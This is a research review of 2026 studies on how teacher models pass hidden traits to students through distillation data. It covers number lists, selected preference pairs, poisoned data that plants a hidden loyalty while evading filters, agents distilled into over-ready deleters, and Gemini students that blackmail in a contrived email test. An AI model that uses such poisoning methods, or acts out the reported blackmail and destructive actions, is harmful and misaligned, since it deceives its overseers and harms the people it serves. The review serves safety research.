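The lean can be very slight. Suppose each example moves the student 0.05 units towards owls, plus 1 unit at random towards or away from them. After 1,000 examples, the consistent part adds up to 50 and the random part typically to about 32. After 40,000 examples, the figures are 2,000 and 200. The random part grows only with the square root of the number of examples, so a trait that is barely detectable in a small dataset can dominate in a large one.

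If the examples only need to lean the right way, one could also pick them out of existing data. Aden-Ali and colleagues do this with preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. They score each pair by

score = lead of the chosen response with the system prompt − its lead without it

where the lead is the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the lead from 2.0 to 2.3, the pair scores 0.3, even if both responses are in English. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them without the system prompt.

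Students trained this way answered in Spanish even though the data contained no Spanish. Other selections of data gave students a preference for an animal or the persona of an evil ruler. Some of these effects appeared in students from different model families.

The theory allows for this because it treats ψ as roughly the same in all models. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe this as a working hypothesis and also assume that fine-tuning changes φ much more than ψ. The hypothesis about ψ can't be fully right for number lists, which usually don't transfer traits between unrelated models. The link between ordinary text and a trait is probably similar in many models, while the link between numbers and a trait is mostly accidental and specific to one model.

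Syla and Li also report that an untrained model lacks the structure behind the approximation, which forms during pretraining. That might help explain why Tang and colleagues saw little transfer at early checkpoints, though neither group tested the connection.

### Choosing which random numbers to learn

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher model. They paired about 20,000 requests to continue a number list with answers made of uniformly random numbers from a computer program. Training a small Llama model on all of these examples barely changed how often it named the elephant as its favourite animal.

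They then compared gradients, much as in the theorem, to estimate whether learning to predict each number in the answers would push the model towards elephants or away from them. They trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists, but masked the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest away from elephants. The share of answers naming the elephant rose from 17% in the original model to 80%. Masking the numbers that pushed hardest towards elephants reduced the share almost to zero, while masking random numbers left it about where it started.

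The method raised the cat's share from 2% to 54% and the wolf's from 4% to 45%, but it hardly changed the polar bear's. The numbers that worked depended on the model, and even on the random seed and the order of the data. When Long and Paulo calculated the influences on the original model instead of one already trained on the numbers, the elephant's share rose only to about 25–28%.

Learning any number thus seems to shift a model's preferences slightly, and with random numbers these shifts normally cancel out. Removing the numbers that shift preferences in one direction leaves the remaining shifts to add up. The numbers themselves carry no information about elephants, so that information must come from the selection. In ordinary subliminal learning, the teacher does the selecting by writing some numbers slightly more often than others.

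Long and Paulo also checked whether a few special numbers were responsible, as with divergence tokens. They ranked all the numbers by estimated influence and masked one tenth of the ranking at a time. The elephant's share rose steadily, from 1% when they masked the tenth of the numbers most favourable to elephants to 50% when they masked the least favourable tenth. The effect was strongest at the extremes but not confined to them. This is compatible with Schrodi and colleagues' finding, because a teacher's lists may concentrate in a few positions the influence that random lists spread over many.

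### Putting the hidden trait into words

If the system prompt "You love cats" affects which numbers the teacher generates, it should be possible to recover the prompt from those numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) proves that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, the system prompt that produced the teacher's answers makes them at least as probable as any other prompt does. Under mild conditions, no other prompt makes them equally probable.

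Trying every possible prompt is out of the question, so their method, SALVE, takes a detour:

1. It places 128 adjustable vectors where the words of a system prompt would go, and trains them to make the number lists as probable as possible, leaving the model's weights alone.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into sentences.
3. It builds up a prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the numbers.

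Hu and colleagues ran this five times for each of four animals, and the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One prompt began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats". LARGO, an earlier method that SALVE builds on, succeeded in 17 of 20. Five other established prompt-search methods, and variants of two of them, never produced a prompt that named the animal. One of the five, which had another language model read examples and propose prompts, produced descriptions of a number-puzzle solver.

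So the trait can be found in the data, even though Cloud and colleagues' classifiers and human readers couldn't find it reliably. SALVE, which needs access to a model's internals, also worked on preference data selected with the log-linear score to produce flattery or misalignment, including when the student was a different model from the one used to select the data.

SALVE sometimes recovered the trait from numbers that had no effect on an ordinary student. Hu and colleagues suspected that the way the student was trained was preventing transfer. They tried adding trainable tokens to the student's system prompt and, separately, training only the table that turns tokens into vectors. Both changes strengthened transfer, including in models that had shown none. A student that seems immune may therefore become susceptible if a developer changes the training method.

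Similar choices probably explain an earlier disagreement. The steering-vector researchers saw no transfer when they trained all of a student's weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. Morgulis and Hewitt, using steered teachers, found that transfer could occur in both cases. Feng and colleagues then obtained it in both cases from prompted teachers by using more data: 500,000 lists for training all the weights and 100,000 for plain gradient descent.

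### Why the student's gains need not remove the trait

A student often surpasses its teacher because training discards irregularities in the teacher's answers. Shrinkage suppresses weak directions, and averaging cancels errors that vary from answer to answer. A trait carried by the mechanisms above is one of the teacher's more regular features, because it shifts thousands of answers slightly in the same direction. So it seems that one training run could remove the teacher's mistakes and keep its trait, much as the student in the line-fitting example lost its teacher's wiggles and kept the error in slope. This is an inference, since these experiments didn't measure both effects in a student that outscored its teacher.

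Feng and colleagues tested part of the inference, that regularization favours the trait. Besides their work with number lists, they trained students on preference pairs selected to convey a love of owls, with a penalty meant to keep the students close to the original model's behaviour. Quadrupling the usual penalty strengthened the students' preference for owls, and at half the usual penalty they barely acquired it.

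The pattern may not hold for complicated traits. Feng and colleagues suspect that a preference for an animal is a simple change, which a restricted student can easily make, and that a complex trait may need more freedom. In their version of the digit experiment, transfer was strongest at an intermediate level of restriction. If complex traits do need more freedom, strong regularization could remove them along with the teacher's random errors.

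Imitation also stops changing the student once its outputs match the teacher's. In the theorem, the student's step is proportional to the remaining difference between their outputs, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a student to prefer owls more strongly than its teacher does.

A student can surpass a teacher whose architecture is completely different, as some of the born-again networks did, but number lists reliably carry a trait only between models with the same or closely related starting weights. Using a student with a different base model should therefore prevent most of this transfer while still allowing the student to surpass its teacher. It offers less protection when the training data is ordinary text, because a trait can then spread through associations that many models share.

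## Experiments across model families: dispositions implanted in the teacher

Number lists are a poor way to pass a trait to an unrelated model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats chose the cat in 1.2% of its answers, down from 2.0% before training. The results for dogs and tigers were no better.

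Most distillation uses ordinary answers to ordinary questions. In several experiments from 2026, researchers gave a teacher a disposition, had it write such answers, and trained students from other model families on them. Shared starting weights can't explain why the disposition transferred in those cases.

### Harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) ran the most thorough of these experiments. They used 22 short scenarios, each with two possible endings. In one, a change carries a 2% chance of injury, and the speaker either holds the change until the risk is gone or treats 2% as low enough to proceed. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B towards the cautious endings and another towards the harm-accepting ones. During training, they pushed each copy's internal activations towards the opposite endings so that it had to learn its own endings firmly.

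They checked the result with ManagerBench, a test in which a model runs an operation and must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original model avoided the harm in 50.6% of these scenarios, the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. All three scored about 74% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

Such training can give misleading results. In a pilot that trained the model to agree or disagree with statements, a control model trained on unrelated statements in the same format showed 59% to 68% of the shift. Tang and Yen therefore switched to scenarios. A new control, trained on neutral choices such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, didn't differ significantly from the original model.

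The teachers then answered science, mathematics and engineering questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept only the 6,943 questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, and trained each student on one teacher's correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The table gives each student's harm avoidance as a percentage. The gap is the difference between the last two kinds of student, calculated before rounding.

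| Student | Before training | Taught by original model | Taught by harm-accepting teacher | Taught by harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |

Tang and Yen repeated the training twice for two of the students, Qwen2.5 and Granite. The gap was 18.7 and 23.2 points in the Qwen2.5 repeats and 18.6 and 16.7 in the Granite repeats, so the table gives the highest of three results for each. Averaged over the three runs, the gap was 74% as large as the teachers' 31.4-point gap for Qwen2.5 and 62% as large for Granite. Granite is the cleaner test, because Qwen2.5 comes from the same developer as the teacher and shares nearly all of its vocabulary.

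A developer who compared each student only with its own starting point would have missed the harm-accepting teacher's influence. None of that teacher's students became significantly less harm-avoiding, and the Ministral student became significantly more harm-avoiding. Learning from the original Qwen3 model made all three students more harm-avoiding, and the harm-accepting teacher's effect is visible only in comparison with that increase.

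The students also improved on held-out MMLU-Pro questions from the subjects they had trained on. Qwen2.5 rose from 36.5% to between 55% and 58%, depending on the teacher, while Ministral gained 6 to 8 points and Granite gained 2 to 4. All of the students still scored well below their teachers' 74%.

The students inherited a disposition narrower than "safety", since the choice of teacher had no consistent effect on whether they complied with harmful requests. The harm-avoiding teacher's students also became less willing to accept damage to property when no person was at risk, so part of their shift was a more general caution.

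Transfer was much weaker with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher. The two Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points, nearly as much as the Qwen teachers, but their students differed by about 14 points for Qwen2.5, 6 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. Tang and Yen didn't isolate the cause. A weaker disposition in the teacher can't be the main cause, since the gap between the teachers was nearly as large as Qwen's. Nor can a difference in developer, since Ministral comes from the same company as this teacher and transfer to it was still weak.

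### Masking 2% of the positions

When students train on number lists, they pick up most of a teacher's preference from divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Tang and Yen found that about 2% of the tokens in the Qwen teachers' worked answers were divergence tokens. They then retrained the students with these tokens masked and, for comparison, with the same number of other tokens masked at random.

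| Positions masked | Gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Gap, Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Masking the divergence tokens reduced the gap by 29% for Qwen2.5, to 19.6, and by 59% for Granite, to 9.5. The Granite result is more convincing because 9.5 is far below the gap in any of its three unmasked runs, while 19.6 is within the range that repeated training of Qwen2.5 produced without masking. Accuracy on held-out questions varied by at most 3.4 points between the versions, and no difference was significant.

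So a student seems to learn skill and disposition partly from different parts of the same answers. Two teachers that solve a problem correctly will agree on most of the next tokens, including most of the formulas and arithmetic, and a student can learn the skill from those. The difference in disposition has to come from something the teachers do differently, and much of that is in the 2%.

This separation is hard to use in practice, because finding the positions requires a second teacher that is equally skilled but lacks the trait. A developer who had such a teacher could distil it instead.

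Much of the gap also remained after masking. A masked word stays in the text, and what the teacher wrote next still depends on it. The method compares only each teacher's top-ranked token, so it misses positions where both teachers rank the same token first but differ in how often they would write something else.

The most common divergence tokens were unrelated to harm, and most were function words, punctuation and formatting symbols. Some words with no obvious link to harm diverged much more often for one teacher than for the other, including "spread", "round" and "highlights" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold", "outcome" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding one. All six, or close forms of them, appear in the scenario endings that the respective teachers had trained on. Part of the signal may therefore come from how Tang and Yen built their teachers, and that part might be missing if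 a disposition arose in some other way.

### Scoring, rewriting and later safety training

The disposition also transferred through on-policy distillation, in which the Qwen3 teachers only scored the students' answers. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5's harm avoidance was 28.4% with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one, and Granite's was 33.4% and 42.5%, respectively. These gaps are smaller than before, but the training settings also differed, so the two methods aren't directly comparable.

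Granite's accuracy on held-out questions fell below its starting level in all nine of these runs. The model took on some of the disposition without gaining any skill, the opposite of what the masking was meant to achieve.

Tang and Yen next tried to remove the signal by having an untrained model paraphrase the teachers' answers. Each of the three student models took a turn as the paraphraser, giving nine pairings of paraphraser and student. In all nine, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained the more harm-avoiding. The gap was 26.5 points in one pairing and only 3.7 in another.

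The model that rewrote the teacher's answers also influenced the student. A Qwen2.5 student's harm avoidance rose 18.6 points from its starting level when Granite rewrote the answers and fell 14.5 points when Ministral did. Ministral was the least harm-avoiding of the three models before training, so it may have passed on its own disposition.

Some safety training after distillation helped. Fine-tuning on 5,000 safety answers cut harm avoidance below 8% in every student and also lowered skill. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, worked much better. The table shows its effect with 5,000 general safety pairs.

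| Student | Teacher | Harm avoidance before | Harm avoidance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |

The difference between the two teachers' students barely shrank for Qwen2.5, but it fell from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite. Granite's harm-accepting student also ended up far more harm-avoiding than the original teacher's student had been before this training. In absolute terms, this is a substantial improvement, although the teacher's influence is still measurable.

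Diluting the data also worked. When half of the training answers came from the original teacher instead of the harm-accepting one, Qwen2.5's harm avoidance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a student taught only by the original. Granite needed three quarters of its training answers to come from the original teacher to reach the same result. Neither student lost a significant amount of skill.

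### Phantom transfer and the objection to its filters

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) studied how an attacker might plant a hidden loyalty through training data. A system prompt told the teacher, usually Gemma-3-12B, to write with positive sentiment towards Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The teacher then gave short answers to the 52,000 everyday instructions in the Alpaca dataset. The researchers removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns for the subject, and every answer in which a language model detected any favourable sentiment. Control students trained on answers from the same teacher without the system prompt.

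Students from several model families picked up the preference. After training on the Gemma teacher's data, GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers to the relevant questions and Catholicism in 64%, while control students stayed near zero. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers and Llama-3.1-8B in 74%. Gemma 4, a newer model from the teacher's own family, named him in only 6%.

GPT-4.1 picked up the disposition implanted in its teacher, Gemma-3-12B, even though GPT-4.1 is the more capable model. In an experiment with another teacher and students of three sizes, the larger students picked up more of the 30 preferences tested. But the training aimed at brevity, and Draganov and colleagues didn't test whether it made any student more skilled.

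The method's filter may miss hints about the hidden subject. According to comments on an earlier post about the method, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Claude Opus, a stronger model than the one used as a filter, found such hints in the filtered data. If recognisable hints remained, the transfer would be ordinary learning from them.

Examples in the later paper partly support this. The pro-British data that passed the first filters included a party list with "bin liners" on it and a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love". A model trained on internet text could easily associate these phrases with Britain.

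Draganov and colleagues' own tests suggest that such obvious leaks aren't the whole explanation. A judge that knew the target and the method removed both of those answers and, in total, at most 5.8% of any dataset. GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining data still named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers, compared with 50% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data instead. One commenter also estimated a chance of about 70% that transfer would survive the removal of everything Opus had noticed.

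Paraphrasing is a harder test because it changes the wording of every answer ("bin liners" became "trash bags"). Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems to understate them. In GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut the preference for Reagan from 78% to 24%, for Catholicism from 66% to 32% and for Stalin from 59% to 22%, although the preference for the United Kingdom rose. For that student, much of the signal evidently lay in the teacher's choice of words.

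Most likely, many answers each carry a faint hint that different models interpret in the same way. A classifier trained on labelled samples distinguished the four poisoned datasets and the clean one with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations between subjects and writing styles during pretraining. Open-ended prompts, which leave a teacher more room for style, also transferred the preference more strongly than narrower ones.

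A commenter on a follow-up post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, argues on similar grounds that this isn't subliminal learning at all. But adding the biased teacher's answers to narrow questions strengthened the effect more than adding clean answers did, which fits that view poorly because such answers leave little room for hints. The commenter suspects that those answers do work through a subliminal channel, so both kinds of transfer may be present.

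### Agents trained on sanitized actions

Agents are models that use tools to take actions, such as moving or deleting files. Engineers often train small agents on the recorded actions, or trajectories, of larger ones. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks where deletion was the right answer, which taught it to delete too readily. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks such as listing files. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained students on the rest.

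The students attempted 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. A student built on the same base model as the teacher took a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, up from 1.2% before training. The result across model families is much less certain. A Qwen2.5-7B student averaged 25.5%, up from 16.2%, but its three training runs gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%.

The controls are another reason for doubt. When a Llama student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, its destructive choices also rose, by 15.2 points. Dang and colleagues attribute this to training on short plans, which teaches an agent to commit to an action at once. They didn't run this control for the Qwen student, so the teacher's trait may not have caused any of its 9.3-point rise. A smaller test, with only 20 shell-command tasks, is better evidence for transfer across families. The teacher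 habitually used the command chmod to fix file permissions, and the Qwen student's use of it as a first choice rose from 0% to 45%.

For students that shared the teacher's base model, a second environment separated the trait from the general effect of training. It let agents investigate before acting and carried out their commands. The controls stayed close to the untrained model there, but the biased teacher's student still acted destructively first in 24.9% of episodes, compared with 4.9% for a control whose teacher had learned reversible actions on the same 150 tasks. The biased teacher's student hadn't become more skilled, since its scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics stayed close to their starting values.

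Dang and colleagues then looked for what still set the sanitized data apart:

- **Style:** The biased teacher's plans ran to about 9 to 14 words, and the original model's to about 65. The control teachers wrote equally short plans, however, so length can't carry the trait.
- **Missing tasks:** The filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the controls'. For some tasks, no plan survived at all.
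- **Wording and tools:** A simple classifier could usually tell the biased teacher's plans from those of the reversible-action control, by phrasing or by the sequence of tools alone. But the biased teacher's visible actions were the milder of the two, so copying them should have made a student more cautious.

The missing tasks are the most troubling finding for anyone who relies on filters, because the pattern of what is missing can reveal the teacher's tendencies even when every remaining plan is harmless. This can't be the only way the tendencies transfer, because transfer also occurred with larger models whose data the filter left mostly intact. Dang and colleagues could not identify what in the data transmits them.

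### Learning to rationalize

*Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) tested whether students pick up a teacher's motivated reasoning, its habit of finding justifications for a conclusion it already favours. The teacher, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to prefer gambles, sometimes explained away a rule that required the safe option. Students trained on its reasoning and answers also became motivated reasoners, including Gemma 4 12B, a Llama-based model and Qwen3.5-9B itself.

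Koghuashvili also trained Qwen students on the original model's answers as controls. The habit could transfer even from dilemmas in which both options were allowed, so checking the training data for rule violations would have found nothing. The data did show the teacher reasoning about gambles, though, which makes this less surprising than transfer through science questions. The finding doesn't establish that any student became better than its teacher.

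### Deliberate traits and students that were never overtaking

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose a trait and strengthened it by training or with a prompt. Traits that a model acquires by accident may be weaker, less consistent or tied to different words. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) makes this criticism of earlier experiments and reports that an unmodified teacher's censorship didn't transfer. By contrast, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traces some of Gemini's unwanted behaviour to its teacher.

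No student in these experiments started behind its teacher and then overtook it. Tang and Yen's students improved but stayed behind their teachers, and GPT-4.1 was ahead of Gemma from the start. The experiments therefore leave open whether a student that overtook its teacher would still take on the disposition. Tang and Yen's design could test this with a student strong enough to surpass its teachers on the same questions.

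## Traits that teachers already had: Gemini and open models

The teacher is usually an existing model that has some unwanted habits nobody planted, and the developer uses it to write training answers for the next model.

Such answers are used in supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns to imitate written answers. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The released models had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning, but the two versions of each model scored very similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating at programming and similar behaviour. Gemini therefore seems to get most of its safety-related traits from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The researchers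 don't extend this claim to other companies' models, and one commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning may be bad at shaping such behaviour.

### Date confusion, blackmail and distress

In June 2026, Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind tried to find out where three of Gemini's traits came from:

- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026. The researchers gave the model 800 requests to summarize documents dated 2026 and counted how often it expressed such doubt.
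- Blackmail comes up in a highly contrived test. The model handles a company's email, learns of an employee's affair, and can use it as leverage.
- Negative emotion is the distress a model expresses when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Another model rates the intensity from 0 to 10.

Removing training answers that show an unwanted trait had worked surprisingly badly on Gemini. To find out why, the researchers compared Gemini 3 Flash with Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't have these traits. They drew 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's fine-tuning data, then trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on four different sets of answers to those same prompts. One set came from Olmo's own data and had been written by two other open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The other three were new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

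The student and the prompts are the same each time, so any difference between two of these students comes from the answers.

The student kept both date confusion and blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher. It had neither when trained on Olmo's answers, and the results with Kimi and GLM as teachers fit the same pattern. Negative emotion did not differ significantly between teachers, but it fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's usual ones.

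A student's scores generally rose and fell with its teacher's, but the levels differed. Students were consistently less confused about the date than their teachers, but more inclined to blackmail. Students in the number-list experiments almost never exceeded their teachers in this way. The teacher's answers may have added to a tendency to blackmail that the student already had after pretraining. Google DeepMind takes the mismatch as evidence against any simple rule that students learn whatever traits their teachers have. The study measured only these traits, so it doesn't show whether any student became more skilled than its teacher.

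A model can also avoid blackmail because it fails to notice the opportunity. This probably explains why Olmo never blackmailed anyone, since its reasoning almost never mentioned the possibility. It doesn't explain the result for the Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers. That student noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others, but was the least likely to take it when it did.

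### Dropping answers and replacing them

The researchers next mixed answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro with Olmo's. When they assigned the answers to prompts at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini answers seemed enough to produce blackmail.

They then looked for the prompts that mattered. A date came up in the answers to 734 of the 10,000 prompts, and role-play in the answers to 540. They tried different treatments of these suspect prompts, and the results had the same form for date confusion (using the prompts with dates) and for blackmail (using the ones with role-play):

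| Suspect prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Still present |

So 5% to 7% of the answers were enough to produce a trait. Replacing those answers removed it, but deleting them had almost no effect.

The third row explains why filtering had disappointing results. After the deletion, the student has no examples of how to behave when a date comes up, but it still has more than 9,000 answers from a model that doubts dates, so it behaves in whatever way fits those answers. Replacement gives it examples of a different behaviour in the situations where the trait would appear.

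The link between role-play and blackmail is less obvious than the one between dates and date confusion. The researchers suggest that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a part, and that a student that acquires this readiness will blackmail too. Many other subsets of Gemini's answers also affected blackmail. One contained its answers to 89 safety-related prompts that Gemini or Olmo had refused. Using these answers, and Olmo's answers to all other prompts, raised the student's rate of blackmail, although the 89 answers made up less than 1% of the data. None of the other subsets affected date confusion more than their size would suggest.

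Replacement needs far fewer new answers than the dilution that worked for Tang and Yen. But it depends on guessing which prompts matter, and a developer who searched the training data for blackmail might never think to check role-play.

### Which explanations the Gemini results weaken

The study began with a list of possible reasons why traits survive filtering. The results bear on them unequally:

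| Possible explanation | Result for date confusion and blackmail |
|---|---|
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the fine-tuning data | Contradicted, because changing the answers removed it |
| The choice of prompts causes the trait | Contradicted as a full explanation, because the prompts stayed the same |
| Subliminal learning | Weakened, because teacher and student started from different weights |
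| The student learns that it is Gemini and acts as texts from pretraining describe Gemini | Weakened, because the three traits responded differently |
| The answers as a whole suggest a certain kind of assistant, which would also have the trait | Still possible, with mild support from the smooth effect of random mixing |
| Mild forms of the trait get past the filter, and the student generalizes from them | Still possible |

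For negative emotion, the first two explanations are still possible. Olmo's prompts may not teach the student how to react to repeated criticism, so it reacts as it learned to in pretraining. Or Gemini's usual prompts may include frustrating tasks whose answers train the student to express distress.

The argument against subliminal learning isn't conclusive, because it can also occur between base models that are "behaviourally matched", and two Gemini models may be similar enough. But subliminal learning doesn't explain why a few hundred answers about dates or role-play had so much influence.

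The two remaining explanations are hard to separate. Suppose a teacher answers a question about a recent film with "as far as I can tell, this hasn't come out yet". That could be a mild case of date confusion that the filter missed, or a sign that the teacher distrusts what users tell it about the present. Either way, the student learns from the content of the teacher's answers, and unrelated base models could learn the same thing.

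### The same traits in open models

An independent replication in July 2026 tested this with teachers and students from different developers. Its author had a teacher answer about 20,000 prompts of the kind used to train Olmo, then used LoRA to fine-tune a student on the answers.

For negative emotion, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B, which sounds unusually distressed when told that it is wrong, and the student was the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B. Before training, a filter removed about 1,000 examples, which were all those with any detectable negative emotion. The student still expressed more distress than a control student taught by a Llama model, even per character of text, so longer answers can't explain the difference.

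The effect was mild. On the scale from 0 to 10, the filtered student averaged 0.68, well below its teacher, and most of its distressed remarks scored only 1 or 2. Stricter filtering, which combined the verdicts of several judges and removed about twice as many examples, lowered the average only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between training runs.

This experiment also tested more directly whether the student acts like Gemma because it believes it is Gemma. The author removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names and trained the student again. It no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it was just as distressed.

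Gemma 4 31B blackmailed almost every time in this version of the test, and the behavior transferred to one student but not to another. A pretrained Qwen3.5-9B student trained on Gemma's answers blackmailed in at most 1% of trials. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super had already been through chat training, and its blackmail rate rose from 4.7% to 25.8% after training on Gemma's answers. Each of its three training runs ended between 21% and 31%.

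Nemotron picked up its teacher's tendency to blackmail even though it is much larger by total size, with 120 billion parameters, of which it uses only 12 billion at a time. However, the replication didn't compare the two models' skill, and the 4.7% comes from Nemotron before training rather than from a student of a teacher that doesn't blackmail.

Why the students differed is unclear. A model needs some competence with tools and reasoning to blackmail anyone in this test, and a Llama student with 3 billion parameters often produced gibberish. But the Qwen student did engage with the scenario. In one run it noticed the emails about the affair, set them aside as personal, and sent a single message about the strategic issue.

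Replacing answers worked much as it had for Gemini. Of the prompts, 844 (4.2%) seemed to involve role-play. Deleting them left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26.2%. Replacing Gemma's answers to them with answers from a Qwen chat model, which blackmailed in 2% of trials, cut the rate to 8.7%. The student trained on the replacement answers is the better control because it saw the same prompts and trained in the same way. Most of the rise above 4.7% depended on which model had answered the role-play prompts.

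### Censorship that transferred

The third trait in the replication was political. Qwen3.5-9B often refuses questions about events such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, or repeats the Chinese state's account of them. On a set of 90 questions, it actively denied about 44% of the documented facts. The student, the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B, denied about 1% before training.

A filter found only 4 China-sensitive examples among the 20,000 and removed them. After training on the rest, the student denied about 35% of the facts. The comparison with the untrained model probably overstates the teacher's influence, since a small model may deny some facts because fine-tuning has taught it to answer everything confidently. Training a student on an uncensored model's answers to the same prompts would show how many of the denials come from fine-tuning alone.

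The author then wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the data. When trained with Qwen's answers to these prompts, the student denied about 48% of the facts, roughly the same share as the teacher. With answers from Gemma, which is more honest on these subjects, it denied about 5%. So the student could learn to state the facts even though Qwen had written the other 20,000 answers.

The source of the 35% is unsettled. The 20,000 prompts contained almost nothing about China, but they did cover other politics, and researchers who followed up the result suspect that material is responsible. A model that defers to official sources when answering questions about other governments could teach a student to do the same for China. The trait would then be broader than censorship about China, and a filter for content about China would miss it.

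### Students that gained skill without the censorship

Yu and colleagues published a result in the opposite direction that same month. Their teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, and their main student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The training was meant to improve financial reasoning.

They tested censorship with 152 pairs of questions. Each pair asks about something politically sensitive in China and about a comparable event elsewhere, such as the famine during the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The difference within a pair separates a reluctance to discuss China from a general reluctance to discuss painful subjects. These are the average scores on the 76 pairs about politics:

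| Model | Questions about China | Matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

The other 76 pairs concern economic events. One pair matches the freezing of deposits at village banks in Henan with the seizure of bank deposits in Cyprus. Across both sets, the teacher's gap was 32.0 points, and the three GPT-OSS models' gaps were between 2.6 and 3.9. The student taught by DeepSeek was no more censored than the self-taught student, which serves as a control.

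Both students became better at financial reasoning than the original model, but this doesn't establish that either outscored DeepSeek. In every training run, the student that learned from its own corrected reasoning did as well as the one that learned from DeepSeek's.

The second finding makes the first weak evidence about students that get their skill from the teacher. If the student could improve as much without DeepSeek, it may have learned very little that was specific to DeepSeek, and so would have had little chance of picking up its censorship. The first finding is still reassuring for anyone with a similar financial task.

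Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models with firms worried about inherited censorship in mind. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, CTGT has been in touch with US officials about the findings while the government debates how to treat Chinese models. CTGT gains if customers come to see distillation as safe, although it doesn't need this particular result to be true, because the models it sells don't use Chinese teachers. In its favour, it has released the questions, scoring instructions and code so others can check the work.

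The company's founder, Cyril Gorlla, posting as cgorlla, described the training method in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. When the student makes a reasoning mistake, the method inserts a hint at that point, and the student trains on about 100 tokens of the corrected continuation, using reverse KL. Critics there objected that the result was a foregone conclusion. The training material came from 220 prompts, none of them about China, and each version of the student saw fewer than 200 examples. Gorlla replied that companies usually distil models for narrow tasks like this one, and that testing whether censorship transfers through unrelated data requires leaving China out.

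The experiment represents a common use of distillation, but the title says that distilling DeepSeek "doesn't transfer censorship", which is a much broader claim than the experiment tested.

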